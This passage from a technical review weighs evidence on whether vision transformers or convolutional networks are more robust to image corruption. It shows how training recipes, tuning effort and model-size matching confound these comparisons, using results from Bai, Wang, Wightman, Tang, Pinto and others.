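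Changing the model sizes did not reverse the result in the 100-epoch runs either. DeiT-S had an error 1.2 points lower than a ResNet-101 trained with the fully aligned recipe. DeiT-Mini, a smaller transformer with about 10 million parameters, clearly beat the 12-million-parameter ResNet-18 under both the fully aligned recipe and the best recipe.

### Distillation and a hybrid network

Bai and colleagues then asked whether a ResNet could learn robustness directly from a transformer. They used knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's class probabilities. They trained with the DeiT recipe and tested each architecture as the other's teacher.

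| Student | Teacher | Student's mCE | Same architecture without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 48.0 |

Each student's robustness stayed close to that of its own architecture. ResNet-50 gained only 1.4 points from a much more robust teacher, and DeiT-S lost only 1.3 points by learning from a weaker one. Changing the augmentation had improved ResNet-50 more than learning from DeiT-S did. Bai and colleagues took these results as evidence that DeiT's robustness comes from its design. The results do support an effect of architecture, but they don't show which part of the architecture is responsible.

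To narrow that down, Bai and colleagues fed the output of a late block of ResNet-18 into DeiT-Mini. The hybrid has about 21 million parameters, close to the other two models, and was trained with the DeiT recipe. It beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, and by 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet. They quote no such gain for ImageNet-C. They concluded that "self-attention-like architectures" are essential. But a transformer block also differs from a ResNet block in its normalization, activation functions and fully connected layers, so adding whole blocks can't show that self-attention is the part that helps.

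*Transformed CNNs* (2021) describes a way to turn some convolutional layers of an already trained network into self-attention layers. The converted networks did better on ImageNet-C, especially at high severities and on images with low contrast, bad weather or blur. However, conversion includes further training, which may explain part of the gain.

### A test where the recipe explained everything

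Comparing the same two architectures on patch attacks gave a very different result. A texture patch attack pastes small textured patches onto an image and optimizes their pattern to cause a mistake. Bai and colleagues used four patches covering at most 10% of the image. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the attacked images correctly, while the default ResNet-50 classified only 19.7% correctly.

Bai and colleagues suspected that augmentation explained the accuracy gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1%, above DeiT-S's, so augmentation explained the whole gap in this case. CutMix had already trained the network on images with patches pasted in from other images.

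The next table sets these results beside those on ImageNet-C. The clean accuracies match, so both columns probably describe the same networks.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy under patch attack | Reported mCE |
|---|---|---|
| No extra augmentation | 19.7% | 57.9 |
| RandAugment and Mixup | 31.7% | 52.3 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 39.8% | 55.1 |
| All three | 48.6% | 54.0 |
| RandAugment and CutMix | 52.4% | 56.3 |

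Of the four combinations, the one that worked best against patch attacks helped least with corruption. A recipe can therefore close the gap between two architectures on one test but leave most of it on another, so "robustness" is too broad to attribute to either architecture or recipe.

Bai and colleagues also brought ResNet-50 level with DeiT-S on a third test, in which attacks make small changes to every pixel and both models have had adversarial training. At first, ResNet-50 resisted 32.3% of these attacks and DeiT-S 40.3%. The transformer's optimizer and augmentations made ResNet-50's adversarial training unstable, but replacing ResNet-50's activation function, ReLU, with the smoother GELU that DeiT uses raised its result to 40.3%. The paper counts this as adopting the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is usually considered part of the architecture. By that definition,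 the gap was architectural, and a small change to ResNet-50's architecture closed it.

### Convolutional networks with parts borrowed from transformers

A year later, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) challenged the claim about self-attention. Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie had also co-written the earlier paper. The team kept the 300-epoch DeiT recipe for all the smaller models and changed only the design of the convolutional networks.

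The experiments began with four modified ResNets, each using about as much computation per image as DeiT-S. All four use depthwise convolution, in which each filter processes a single channel of the features, so large filters need little computation. Three of them also widen the features inside each block to four times their input width, and differ in whether the depthwise layer comes early, in the middle or late. All four had clean accuracies between 79.6% and 80.0%, close to DeiT-S at 79.8%. Yet they scored between 47.7 and 50.1 on corrupted images (lower is better), well behind DeiT-S at 42.8, and neither the recipe nor clean accuracy can explain that gap.

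Wang and colleagues then borrowed three features from transformers.

A ResNet begins with overlapping filters and shrinks the image in stages. Wang and colleagues replaced this beginning with a "patchify stem", which divides the image into separate patches in one step, as a vision transformer does. Patches 4 pixels wide made little difference to robustness or slightly reduced it, while 8-pixel patches improved it. Patches 16 pixels wide lowered corruption error by 4.0 to 5.8 points, but they also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.2 to 2.1 points.

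The usual convolution covers only a 3×3 neighbourhood, far less than self-attention does. Increasing the filter size to between 5×5 and 13×13 generally improved both clean accuracy and robustness, though the gains shrank as the filters grew.

**Fewer activation and normalization layers.** A ResNet block normally has three activation layers and three normalization layers, and a transformer block has fewer of each. Wang and colleagues kept one of each per block. The results depended heavily on the position of the layers they kept. In one network, keeping the wrong activation layer raised the error from 47.9 to 65.0 and cut clean accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8%.

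The table shows reported mCE for each network, with the last column averaged over three random seeds.

| Network | Baseline | 16-pixel patches only | Fewer layers only | All three changes | All three, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise | 50.1 | 44.3 | 49.3 | 42.3 | 41.7 ± 0.6 |
| Widened, depthwise in the middle | 47.7 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 42.1 | 41.9 ± 0.2 |
| Widened, depthwise early | 47.9 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 40.9 | 41.2 ± 0.4 |
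| Widened, depthwise late | 49.0 | 43.8 | 46.4 | 41.6 | 41.8 ± 0.2 |

With all three changes, every network had a lower error than DeiT-S's 42.8, and clean accuracy was between 79.0% and 79.9%. But the margins are small, and Wang and colleagues chose the filter sizes and layer positions using the test results, without tuning DeiT-S in the same way. This is strong evidence that convolutional networks can match DeiT-S on ImageNet-C, but weaker evidence that they beat it.

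Patches alone supplied between 57% and 93% of the total improvement, depending on the network. Adding the other changes did not always improve the result further. For the network with the depthwise layer in the middle, patches and larger filters reached 41.1, but also reducing the number of layers worsened the result to 42.1.

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the patchify stem with four small overlapping convolutions, each of which halves the image's width and height. These shrink the image by the same factor of 16, but the networks' errors stayed between 46.2 and 49.0. Rapid shrinking is therefore not enough, and the benefit seems to depend on reading the image in large, separate pieces. The patchify stem brought other changes, though, because the researchers had to remove later shrinking steps and add blocks to keep computation similar.

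### From self-attention to other parts of the design

These results weaken the case that self-attention explains the gains, but they don't support the recipe as the explanation either. The baseline and final networks were trained with the same recipe, yet their errors differ by 5.6 to 7.8 points, so the difference comes from the architecture. None of the networks contains self-attention. Bai and colleagues were therefore right that much of the gap under the DeiT recipe came from the architecture, but they attributed it to the wrong part of the architecture, or at least to too small a part.

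Self-attention is not sufficient either. In Wang and colleagues' comparison with other published designs, the transformer Swin-T scored 48.4, worse than their best unmodified convolutional baseline. ConvNeXt-T, which has no self-attention, scored 41.6. The developers' recipes for these two models differ in some details from the DeiT recipe, so small differences between them and the other networks mean little.

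Self-attention may still contribute to DeiT-S's robustness. Wang and colleagues added transformer features to convolutional networks but did not remove any from DeiT-S, so they did not measure how much its robustness depends on its patches or attention layers. DeiT-S also kept a lead on ImageNet-A, with 19.9% accuracy against 11.8% to 14.0% for the modified ResNets. Larger input images narrowed that lead, perhaps because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small.

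In a repeat of the distillation experiment with DeiT-S as the teacher, the four baseline networks scored between 47.9 and 50.8, and the modified ones between 41.0 and 42.4. Most of these scores are within a point of the same network's score without a teacher. Robustness again depended on the student's architecture, but this time a convolutional student could be as robust as its transformer teacher, so ResNet-50's failure to learn from DeiT-S did not mean that robustness needs self-attention.

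The evidence from larger models is harder to interpret because the training recipes differed. Wang and colleagues scaled up their four networks to about the same computation as DeiT-B. Three of them scored between 35.1 and 35.6, compared with 37.9 for DeiT-B, and the fourth was slightly worse than DeiT-B, at 38.8. But they trained these networks with the ConvNeXt-B recipe, and in a footnote they say only that the DeiT recipe did not significantly improve performance in this case. The two recipes are similar, but the lead is only two or three points, so the remaining differences could matter.

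One of their techniques, structural re-parameterization, is hard to classify as either architecture or recipe. It trains a block with several parallel branches and then merges them mathematically into one. The final architecture is unchanged, which makes this look like a change of recipe, but the network has a different structure during training. The technique lowered one network's error from 41.6 to 38.1 but changed the other three networks' errors by no more than 1.2 points.

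Despite the follow-up, *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) still credits self-attention itself for the transformers' advantage on ImageNet-C, citing Bai and colleagues. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) is more careful, noting that early claims often relied on comparisons between large, heavily pretrained transformers and smaller convolutional networks.

### Dividing a gap into recipe and components

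Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, studied the same gap, hoping to show that self-attention improves robustness. They improved a ResNet-50 step by step and compared it with ViT-S, a small vision transformer trained with the DeiT recipe. Their mCE uses AlexNet normalization.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
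| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 38.8% | 76.7 |
| With the DeiT recipe | 79.0% | 43.9% | 69.7 |
| And squeeze-and-excitation | 79.8% | 50.1% | 63.1 |
| And strided convolution | 80.2% | 52.1% | 61.6 |
| ViT-S with the DeiT recipe | 79.9% | 58.0% | 56.2 |

Squeeze-and-excitation averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to strengthen some channels and weaken others. Strided convolution is a different way to shrink the features between stages. Of the 20.5 points between the first and last rows, the recipe accounts for 7.0, these two components for 8.1, and the remaining differences between the architectures for 5.4. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the last 5.4 points may come from self-attention, but they did not try ResNet-50 with the large patches or large filters that closed the gap for Wang and colleagues.

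The estimate of the recipe's share may also be too low. Zhou and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained with the DeiT recipe, classified 43.9% of corrupted images correctly. With the 300-epoch DeiT recipe, Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an error of 50.3 and Wang and colleagues' had an error of 51.2, which would mean accuracies of about 49% to 50%. Zhou and colleagues' own comparison with published models lists another ResNet-50 with 79% accuracy on clean images and 50.6% on corrupted ones, which corresponds to an mCE of about 62 or 63. If 50.6% is the right figure for the recipe alone, the recipe accounts for about 14 of the 20.5 points.

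The ViT-S result is further evidence that the other two studies report plain average errors. Both give DeiT-S's mCE as 42.8, which is very close to ViT-S's average error of 42.0% but far from ViT-S's AlexNet-normalized mCE of 56.2.

Zhou and colleagues also argued that global self-attention retains a robustness advantage over ConvNeXt, but this depends on how they measure robustness. ConvNeXt-T classified 59.1% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 58.1% for DeiT-S, which uses global self-attention. DeiT-S leads only on retention (accuracy on corrupted images divided by clean accuracy), by 72.7% to 72.0%. ConvNeXt-T has more parameters and higher clean accuracy, so neither comparison isolates the effect of self-attention.

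### A light recipe for 49 architectures

Under a different shared recipe, the ranking of transformers and convolutional networks reverses. In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 architectures from 15 families on ImageNet for 100 epochs. The recipe included a cosine schedule, label smoothing and light augmentation (random crops, flips and color changes), but not RandAugment, Mixup or CutMix. The five best architectures on ImageNet-C were all convolutional, led by ResNeXt-101, a large variant of ResNet. They concluded that convolutional networks are more robust than transformers to natural corruption when model size and training are comparable.

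They called their training settings aligned, but the optimizer still differed between architecture families. Convolutional networks used SGD, while transformers and MLP-Mixers used AdamW, with a much lower learning rate and stronger weight decay, because they would have failed to train with SGD. The light recipe also suited the transformers badly. ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% clean accuracy, nearly ten points below the much smaller ResNet-50.

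The next table shows how these two networks scored after Tang and colleagues changed the way they were trained. The score is one minus mCE, so higher is better. The paper's formula uses AlexNet's errors, but ResNet-50's score is plausible only if it is average accuracy.

| Network and training | Score on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, light recipe | 41.4 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 42.7 |
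| ViT-B/16, light recipe | 30.0 |
| ViT-B/16, light recipe with dropout | 40.5 |
| ViT-B/16, recipe designed for transformers | 41.5 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 50.2 |

Adding dropout alone removed almost all of ViT-B/16's deficit. The recipe designed for transformers, which includes Mixup and AutoAugment, brought it level with ResNet-50 and raised its clean accuracy to 75.1%. That is low for this architecture, since Bai and colleagues reached 81.8% with DeiT-B, so a better-trained ViT-B/16 might have done better. Pretraining on more images put ViT-B/16 well ahead of ResNet-50.

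Tang and colleagues said their results conflicted with earlier studies because those studies had given strong augmentation to transformers but not to convolutional networks. That criticism is fair for comparisons between released models, but it does not apply to the aligned runs of Bai and colleagues, who gave ResNet-50 the same augmentation as DeiT-S and still found DeiT-S ahead. The two studies disagree because they measured the effect of architecture under different recipes, and a shared recipe can favour one architecture over another.

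RobustART took about 20 GPU-years of computing. Newer studies often train each architecture family with its usual recipe instead of a shared one. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for example, trains convolutional networks with the official PyTorch recipes, ViT with the DeiT recipe, and other transformers and Mamba models with the procedures from their original papers. This doesn't affect its results for methods applied within one architecture, but comparisons across its architectures have the same confound as those from 2021.

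### Thousands of small networks with identical training

With smaller images, researchers can test far more designs under the same recipe. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tested every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201, a collection built for research on automated network design. Each network repeats a small block, called a cell, with six connections. Each connection holds one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, average pooling, a shortcut that passes the features on unchanged, or nothing. That gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct networks.

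All the networks trained for 200 epochs with only random flips and crops. Jung and colleagues point out that these augmentations should not affect performance on the 15 corruptions, so overlap between the augmentations and the corruptions can't explain any differences. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy varied widely between networks for most corruption types, and the spread generally grew with severity. Since the networks shared a recipe, cell design must have caused most of that spread.

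Much of the spread in robustness went together with clean accuracy. The best network for corrupted images averaged 58.6% accuracy over all corruptions and severities. Jung and colleagues also ran four automated searches that selected only for clean accuracy, and these found networks that averaged between 55.5% and 56.9%, within about three points of the best. Networks with more convolution weights also tended to be more robust, so part of the spread reflects size.

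The remaining differences can depend on small details. The cell with the best clean accuracy and the cell with the best accuracy on corrupted images differ in only two of their six operations. Every change to a single operation in the first cell lowered both accuracies, so a search that altered one operation at a time and accepted only improvements would have stopped there. The networks' rankings on different corruption types were mostly uncorrelated, so a design that does well on one type may do poorly on another.

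Jung and colleagues looked at cells with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, which all have the same number of parameters. Most of the 20 most robust cells placed the two convolutions in sequence rather than side by side. The researchers offered this as a first observation, and it comes from images 32 pixels wide and networks without self-attention. They also describe their dataset as complementary to research on training methods. They trained every cell with the same light recipe, and stronger augmentation could change the cells' robustness ranking, as it did for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 in RobustART.

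## Why a shared recipe can still favour one architecture

Tang and colleagues trained transformers and convolutional networks with one shared recipe, Bai and colleagues used a different one, and the two studies ranked the architectures in opposite order. Wightman and colleagues offer a general explanation for such conflicts. People develop a recipe by trying settings on a particular architecture and keeping what works. A shared recipe can still suit one network better than another, because the best settings for one architecture need not be the best for another.

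### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S under two recipes

To demonstrate the problem, Wightman and colleagues tuned one recipe (A2) for ResNet-50 and another (T2) for DeiT-S, both with the same batch size and 300 epochs. (These names are unrelated to the earlier symbols $A_2$ and $T_2$.) They then trained each network with both recipes and measured accuracy on the ImageNet validation set and on ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 photographs.

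| Test set and network | Recipe A2 | Recipe T2 | Change from A2 to T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation: ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% | −0.7 |
| Validation: DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% | +0.8 |
| Validation: DeiT-S minus ResNet-50 | −0.3 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| ImageNet-V2: ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 67.9% | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-V2: DeiT-S | 68.1% | 69.2% | +1.1 |
| ImageNet-V2: DeiT-S minus ResNet-50 | +0.2 | +1.3 | +1.1 |

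All the test photographs were unmodified, so the experiment shows that a recipe can determine which architecture scores higher, but not how large the effect would be on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C.

On the validation set, the effect of choosing DeiT-S over ResNet-50 is −0.3 points under A2 and +1.2 under T2. The average effect and the interaction are

$$\frac{-0.3 + 1.2}{2} = 0.45, \qquad 1.2 - (-0.3) = 1.5$$

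The interaction is more than three times the average effect. A researcher who used only A2 would report that ResNet-50 is slightly better, and one who used only T2 would report the opposite.

Random variation is very unlikely to explain the interaction. Across seeds, ResNet-50's validation accuracy under A2 had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If the other three combinations vary as much, the interaction has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, far below its size of 1.5 points. ResNet-50's lead under A2 is less certain. The run in the table reached 79.85%, but the average over 100 seeds was 79.72%, which would reduce the lead to about 0.1 points. On ImageNet-V2, DeiT-S led under both recipes, but its 0.2-point lead under A2 is smaller than ResNet-50's standard deviation across seeds (0.23 points).

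Wightman and colleagues also applied their three ResNet-50 recipes to other architectures without adjusting them.

| Recipe | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, 600 epochs | 80.4% | 80.6% | +0.2 |
| A2, 300 epochs | 79.8% | 79.6% | −0.2 |
| A3, 100 epochs with smaller training images | 78.1% | 73.8% | −4.3 |
| Each network's earlier standard recipe | 76.1% | 79.8% | +3.7 |

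The last row compares the networks as people usually downloaded them at the time, and it gives DeiT-S its largest lead. (The A2 difference is −0.2 here and −0.3 above because the paper rounds 79.85 both ways.)

### Why architectures respond differently to the same recipe

One cause is the optimizer. For ResNet-50 with medium-sized batches, Wightman and colleagues got similar results with SGD and AdamW. But they struggled to make SGD converge with A2's loss, binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The optimizer therefore has to suit the loss and batch size as well as the architecture.

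Tang and colleagues found that switching from SGD to AdamW raised the ImageNet-C score of MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, from 30.2 to 36.5 (higher is better). The same switch made ResNets less robust in most of their tests, as it did in Bai and colleagues' experiments. The optimizer's settings also matter. Under A2, lowering only the learning rate, from 0.005 to 0.002, reduced ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 1.6 points, more than any difference between the architectures in the crossed experiment.

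Larger networks usually need more regularization because they can fit the training images more closely. Strengthening RandAugment, Mixup and stochastic depth raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 81.8% under plain A2 to 82.4%. A comparison under plain A2 would therefore understate its advantage over ResNet-50, giving 2.0 points instead of 2.6.

Transformers may need different regularization from convolutional networks, even at similar sizes. *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) compares the two on corrupted images, using the same SGD settings and weight decay for all the networks to isolate the effect of architecture. The paper acknowledges that other settings, such as a higher weight decay, might have helped the transformers.

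Strong regularization can also cause underfitting, where training ends before a network has learned enough from the data. Stochastic depth lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 78.1% to 77.6% in 100-epoch runs but raised it from 79.9% to 80.4% in 600-epoch runs. Wightman and colleagues note that both stochastic depth and repeated augmentation slow early training.

Some architectures also lose more than others when training is short. Between A2 and A3, ResNet-50 lost 1.7 points and DeiT-S lost 5.8. The shorter training may not be the only reason, because A3 also uses training images 160 pixels wide instead of 224, which leaves DeiT-S with 100 patches per image instead of 196. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about 100-epoch comparisons, which include RobustART and most of Bai and colleagues' runs.

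### Crossed designs with corrupted images

In *How to augment your ViTs?*, Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 and the similar-sized ViT-S for 100 epochs with eight augmentation schemes, each with and without the consistency loss from AugMix, and tested the models on ImageNet-C. They removed the operations in RandAugment and AugMix that overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions. One scheme was their own StyleAug, which repaints each training image in the style of another image from the same batch and blends the result with the original in roughly equal parts.

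The consistency loss raised ViT-S's accuracy on corrupted images by close to five points with many of the augmentations. For ResNet-50, it helped with some and hurt with others. ResNet-50 did best with RandAugment and AugMix, and ViT-S with StyleAug, all combined with the consistency loss. The best ViT-S was more accurate on corrupted images than any of the ResNet-50s, although ViT-S was less accurate on clean images.

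These results are direct evidence of an interaction on ImageNet-C. For the consistency loss, it is probably several points, but readers can't calculate it exactly because Umakantha and colleagues published bar charts without the underlying numbers. Both networks used AdamW, which may have put ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. Runs with the consistency loss also used much smaller batches (200 instead of 512 for ResNet-50), so the measured effect of the loss includes any effect of batch size.

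In RobustART, Tang and colleagues switched one training technique on or off at a time, but they tested each technique on only a few architectures, so the design is partly crossed. AugMix raised ResNet-50's ImageNet-C score from 41.4 to 44.3 and MLP-Mixer-B/16's from 26.6 to 40.3. This cut ResNet-50's lead from 14.8 points to 4.0, an interaction of 10.8 points between architecture and training technique.

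Adversarial training made convolutional networks less robust to corruption but transformers and MLP-Mixers slightly more robust. A milder version, which mixes clean and attacked images in equal numbers, raised ViT-B/16's score from 30.0 to 42.3.

Tang and colleagues concluded that no training technique improves robustness for every architecture, so fair comparisons should align the techniques. The first conclusion weakens the second, because if techniques help some architectures and hurt others, any aligned set will favour some architectures, and so will a recipe that uses none of the techniques.

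No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported corruption error for every combination of several architectures and complete recipes. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) comes closest, testing ResNet-18, a Wide ResNet and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10-C. It includes Wide ResNets trained with two seeds for each of six recipe settings, including Mixup, label smoothing and sharpness-aware training. But the paper is meant to test whether measurements on clean data predict performance on altered data, and it trains the transformer with a DeiT-style recipe that the convolutional networks don't share.

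Other recent studies use crossed designs but measure different outcomes. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) trains five small architectures with six optimizer configurations each to study how their weights change. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) estimates interactions in networks fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks. It finds that TRADES, a loss that balances accuracy against stability under attack, has a larger advantage over standard adversarial training in larger networks. Both studies show that researchers can estimate interactions across many combinations, so the lack of similar work on ImageNet-C probably has more to do with cost than with method.

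### Each architecture with its own recipe

Researchers can also drop the shared recipe and compare each architecture as its developers trained it. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) did this in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* because they thought that aligning recipes often hurts one architecture's performance. Their example was Bai and colleagues' DeiT, which became much less accurate when trained for 100 epochs instead of 300, with less augmentation and regularization.

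This is a fair objection to the 100-epoch runs. Bai and colleagues also compared the networks under the full DeiT recipe, but that recipe probably disadvantaged ResNet-50. Wightman and colleagues report that ResNet-50 reaches 78.4% clean accuracy with the DeiT recipe, 1.4 points lower than with their A2 recipe.

Pinto and colleagues took 13 checkpoints from timm: six BiT models, three ConvNeXts, two ViTs and two Swins. All had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet. They tested the models on natural shifts, meaning real changes in the kind of picture, rather than the artificial corruptions in ImageNet-C. The test sets included ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which has artistic renderings such as paintings. The table shows seven of the models.

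| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 85.5% | 52.6% | 62.5% | 75.4% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | 87 | 84.7% | 49.7% | 59.6% | 74.7% | 45.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 86.3% | 58.2% | 64.6% | 76.8% | 50.1% |
| Swin-L | 195 | 85.8% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 76.7% | 48.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.4% | 47.1% | 61.5% | 74.3% | 46.0% |
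| ConvNeXt-XL | 348 | 86.6% | 61.1% | 66.0% | 77.2% | 52.7% |
| BiT ResNet-152x4 | 936 | 78.2% | 30.8% | 47.6% | 67.1% | 35.1% |

They concluded that there was "no clear winner" between the two families in either accuracy or calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its actual rate of correct answers. ViT-B/16 had the lowest calibration error on the clean validation images, Swin-L on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-V2.

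ConvNeXt-XL was the most accurate model on all four shifted datasets. Among models of almost equal size, ConvNeXt-B beat Swin-B on all four and ConvNeXt-L beat Swin-L on three, though often by less than a percentage point. Self-attention, which ConvNeXt lacks, therefore seems unnecessary for robustness to natural shifts too.

Results on natural shifts are weaker evidence about corruption error, because a model can do well on one and less well on the other. The modified ResNets, for example, matched DeiT-S on ImageNet-C but trailed it on ImageNet-A. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k also narrowed ConvNeXt-B's lead over Swin-B on ImageNet-R, from 4.5 points for versions trained only on ImageNet-1k to 2.7 points.

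How researchers prepare test images can also favour one architecture. For the results above, Pinto and colleagues shrank every image and cropped it to 224 pixels. When they switched to the preparation that timm recommends for each model, the other families' scores changed little, but BiT's ResNet-152x4 improved from 78.2% to 84.5% on clean images. On ImageNet-A it rose from 30.8% to 58.5%, which put it ahead of ConvNeXt-B.

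This probably also explains why BiT's clean accuracy in Paul and Chen's comparison with ViT was almost six points below its published value. Paul and Chen compared ViT-L/16 with BiT ResNet-101x3. When Pinto and colleagues tested a BiT model of that size, it scored six points lower with the standard preparation than with the recommended one. Part of ViT's lead in that early comparison may therefore come from the test procedure.

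### Three definitions of the architecture effect

An estimand is the quantity a study is designed to estimate. Studies of architecture use at least three, and the crossed experiment produces a different result for each.

| Estimand | Definition | DeiT-S minus ResNet-50, validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Effect under a fixed recipe | $f(\text{DeiT-S}, T) - f(\text{ResNet-50}, T)$ | −0.3 with A2, +1.2 with T2 |
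| Effect at each architecture's best recipe | $\max_T f(\text{DeiT-S}, T) - \max_T f(\text{ResNet-50}, T)$ | 80.4 − 79.9 = +0.5 |
| Effect averaged over recipes | Mean of the fixed-recipe effects | +0.45 |

The fixed-recipe effect is useful to a team that wants to swap the network in an existing training pipeline, and it is the easiest effect to measure. *Beyond ImageNet* (2025), for example, trains 11 lightweight architectures from scratch on seven datasets under one protocol, which includes CutMix. The paper presents this as separating architecture from training choices. The shared protocol prevents differences in training from affecting the ranking, but another protocol could produce a different ranking.

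The best-recipe effect matters more to developers who can tune whichever network they choose. In practice, "best" means the best recipe found so far, and newer recipes can change the result. ResNet-50's published clean accuracy ranged from 75.2% to 79.5% before Wightman and colleagues raised it to 80.4% with the A1 recipe. Ye, He and colleagues (2023), in *Stimulative Training++*, then reached 81.0% with the same architecture by also training randomly chosen parts of the network to agree with the whole network. That 0.6-point gain is larger than the best-recipe difference in the table.

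An average over recipes shows whether an architecture tends to do better, but the result depends on which recipes the researcher includes. Adding A1 and A3 to the crossed experiment would change the average from +0.45 to −0.8, mainly because DeiT-S did badly under A3. The average also hides cases where the better architecture changes with the recipe, so it is more informative alongside the effect under each recipe.

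The best recipe for clean accuracy may not be the best for ImageNet-C, so corruption studies must also choose which of the two to tune for. CutMix, for example, usually improves clean accuracy but does little to reduce corruption error. A researcher could choose each architecture's recipe by its accuracy on the four extra corruption types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning, and use the 15 standard types only for the final comparison.

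### Equal tuning budgets

Comparing architectures by their best recipes is fair only if both receive similar tuning effort. Trying more settings may uncover a better recipe, but it also makes a high score by chance more likely. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the largest that Wang and colleagues found across seeds on corrupted images. Chance alone would then put the best of the 20 about 1.1 points above the average. Wang and colleagues' modified ResNets beat DeiT-S by about that much, after a search that covered only the ResNets.

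Equal tuning effort is hard to define. Wightman and colleagues fixed the epochs and batch size and worked hard on both recipes, but they did not set an equal number of trials. Even that might have been unfair, since researchers had spent years improving ResNet training before DeiT existed. The same number of trials can also take more computing for one architecture than the other. A 300-epoch run under the A2 recipe took 220 GPU-hours for ResNet-50 and 272 for DeiT-S.

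In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model proposes a network and its training recipe together, so either could explain an improvement. To separate their effects, the researchers kept the first proposed architecture and let the model tune only its recipe for 160 evaluations. Recipe tuning helped on all six tasks, but searching for a new architecture helped far more on five of them.

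They also retrained the final architectures with the fixed recipe of einspace, an earlier search method, and still beat einspace on four of the six tasks. The tasks do not test image corruption, but the same two checks would work for corruption robustness.

### Parameters, computation or clean accuracy

Researchers who train architectures with the same recipe must still choose which model sizes to compare. Wightman and colleagues measured three networks of broadly similar size on the same GPU.

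| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Images per second | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 2,537 | 1,155 |
| DeiT-S | 22.0 | 4.6 | 1,762 | 682 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 19.0 | 4.2 | 561 | 5,058 |

Models with similar parameter or operation counts can still differ in speed and memory use, so whether a comparison is fair depends on which measure is used. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are close in parameters and operations, but DeiT-S processes 31% fewer images per second and needs 41% less memory. EfficientNet-B4, which takes larger input images, needs about as many operations as ResNet-50 but runs at less than a quarter of the speed.

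Pinto and colleagues object particularly to matching models by parameter count. Two versions of ViT-L each have about 305 million parameters, but the one with 16-pixel patches needs four times as many operations as the one with 32-pixel patches. They also tried two more elaborate measures of complexity, calculated from a network's weights, but neither worked across model families. They argue that someone with limited memory and computing power would choose the best model that fits. For that purpose, matching speed or memory makes more sense than matching parameters.

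Parameter counts can help check whether a larger network did better simply because it was larger, but equal counts don't mean that two networks have the same capacity to learn.

Matching models by clean accuracy instead of parameter count can change the result substantially. In Bai and colleagues' 300-epoch runs, DeiT-S beat ResNet-50, which has a similar number of parameters, by 7.5 points on corrupted images, but it beat ResNet-101, which has similar clean accuracy, by only 3.0. The first gap includes any robustness that comes with DeiT-S's higher clean accuracy, while the second comparison uses a larger convolutional network to match that accuracy. Which comparison is more relevant depends on whether higher clean accuracy counts as part of the architecture's benefit or as a separate explanation for the robustness gain.

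## Effective robustness and the correction for clean accuracy

Bai and colleagues allowed for DeiT-S's higher clean accuracy by comparing it with ResNet-101 instead of ResNet-50. This approach only works if a network with similar clean accuracy exists. A statistical correction removes the need for a matching network. Researchers use a group of ordinary models to estimate how well a network with a given clean accuracy should do on altered images, then measure how far a particular network's accuracy on those images is above or below the estimate.

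### Effective and relative robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, developed this correction and applied it to 204 ImageNet models. They counted 78 as standard, meaning that the developers trained them on ordinary ImageNet without aiming for robustness. Another 86 had a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 had much more training data. (These counts add up to 194, ten short of the stated total.)

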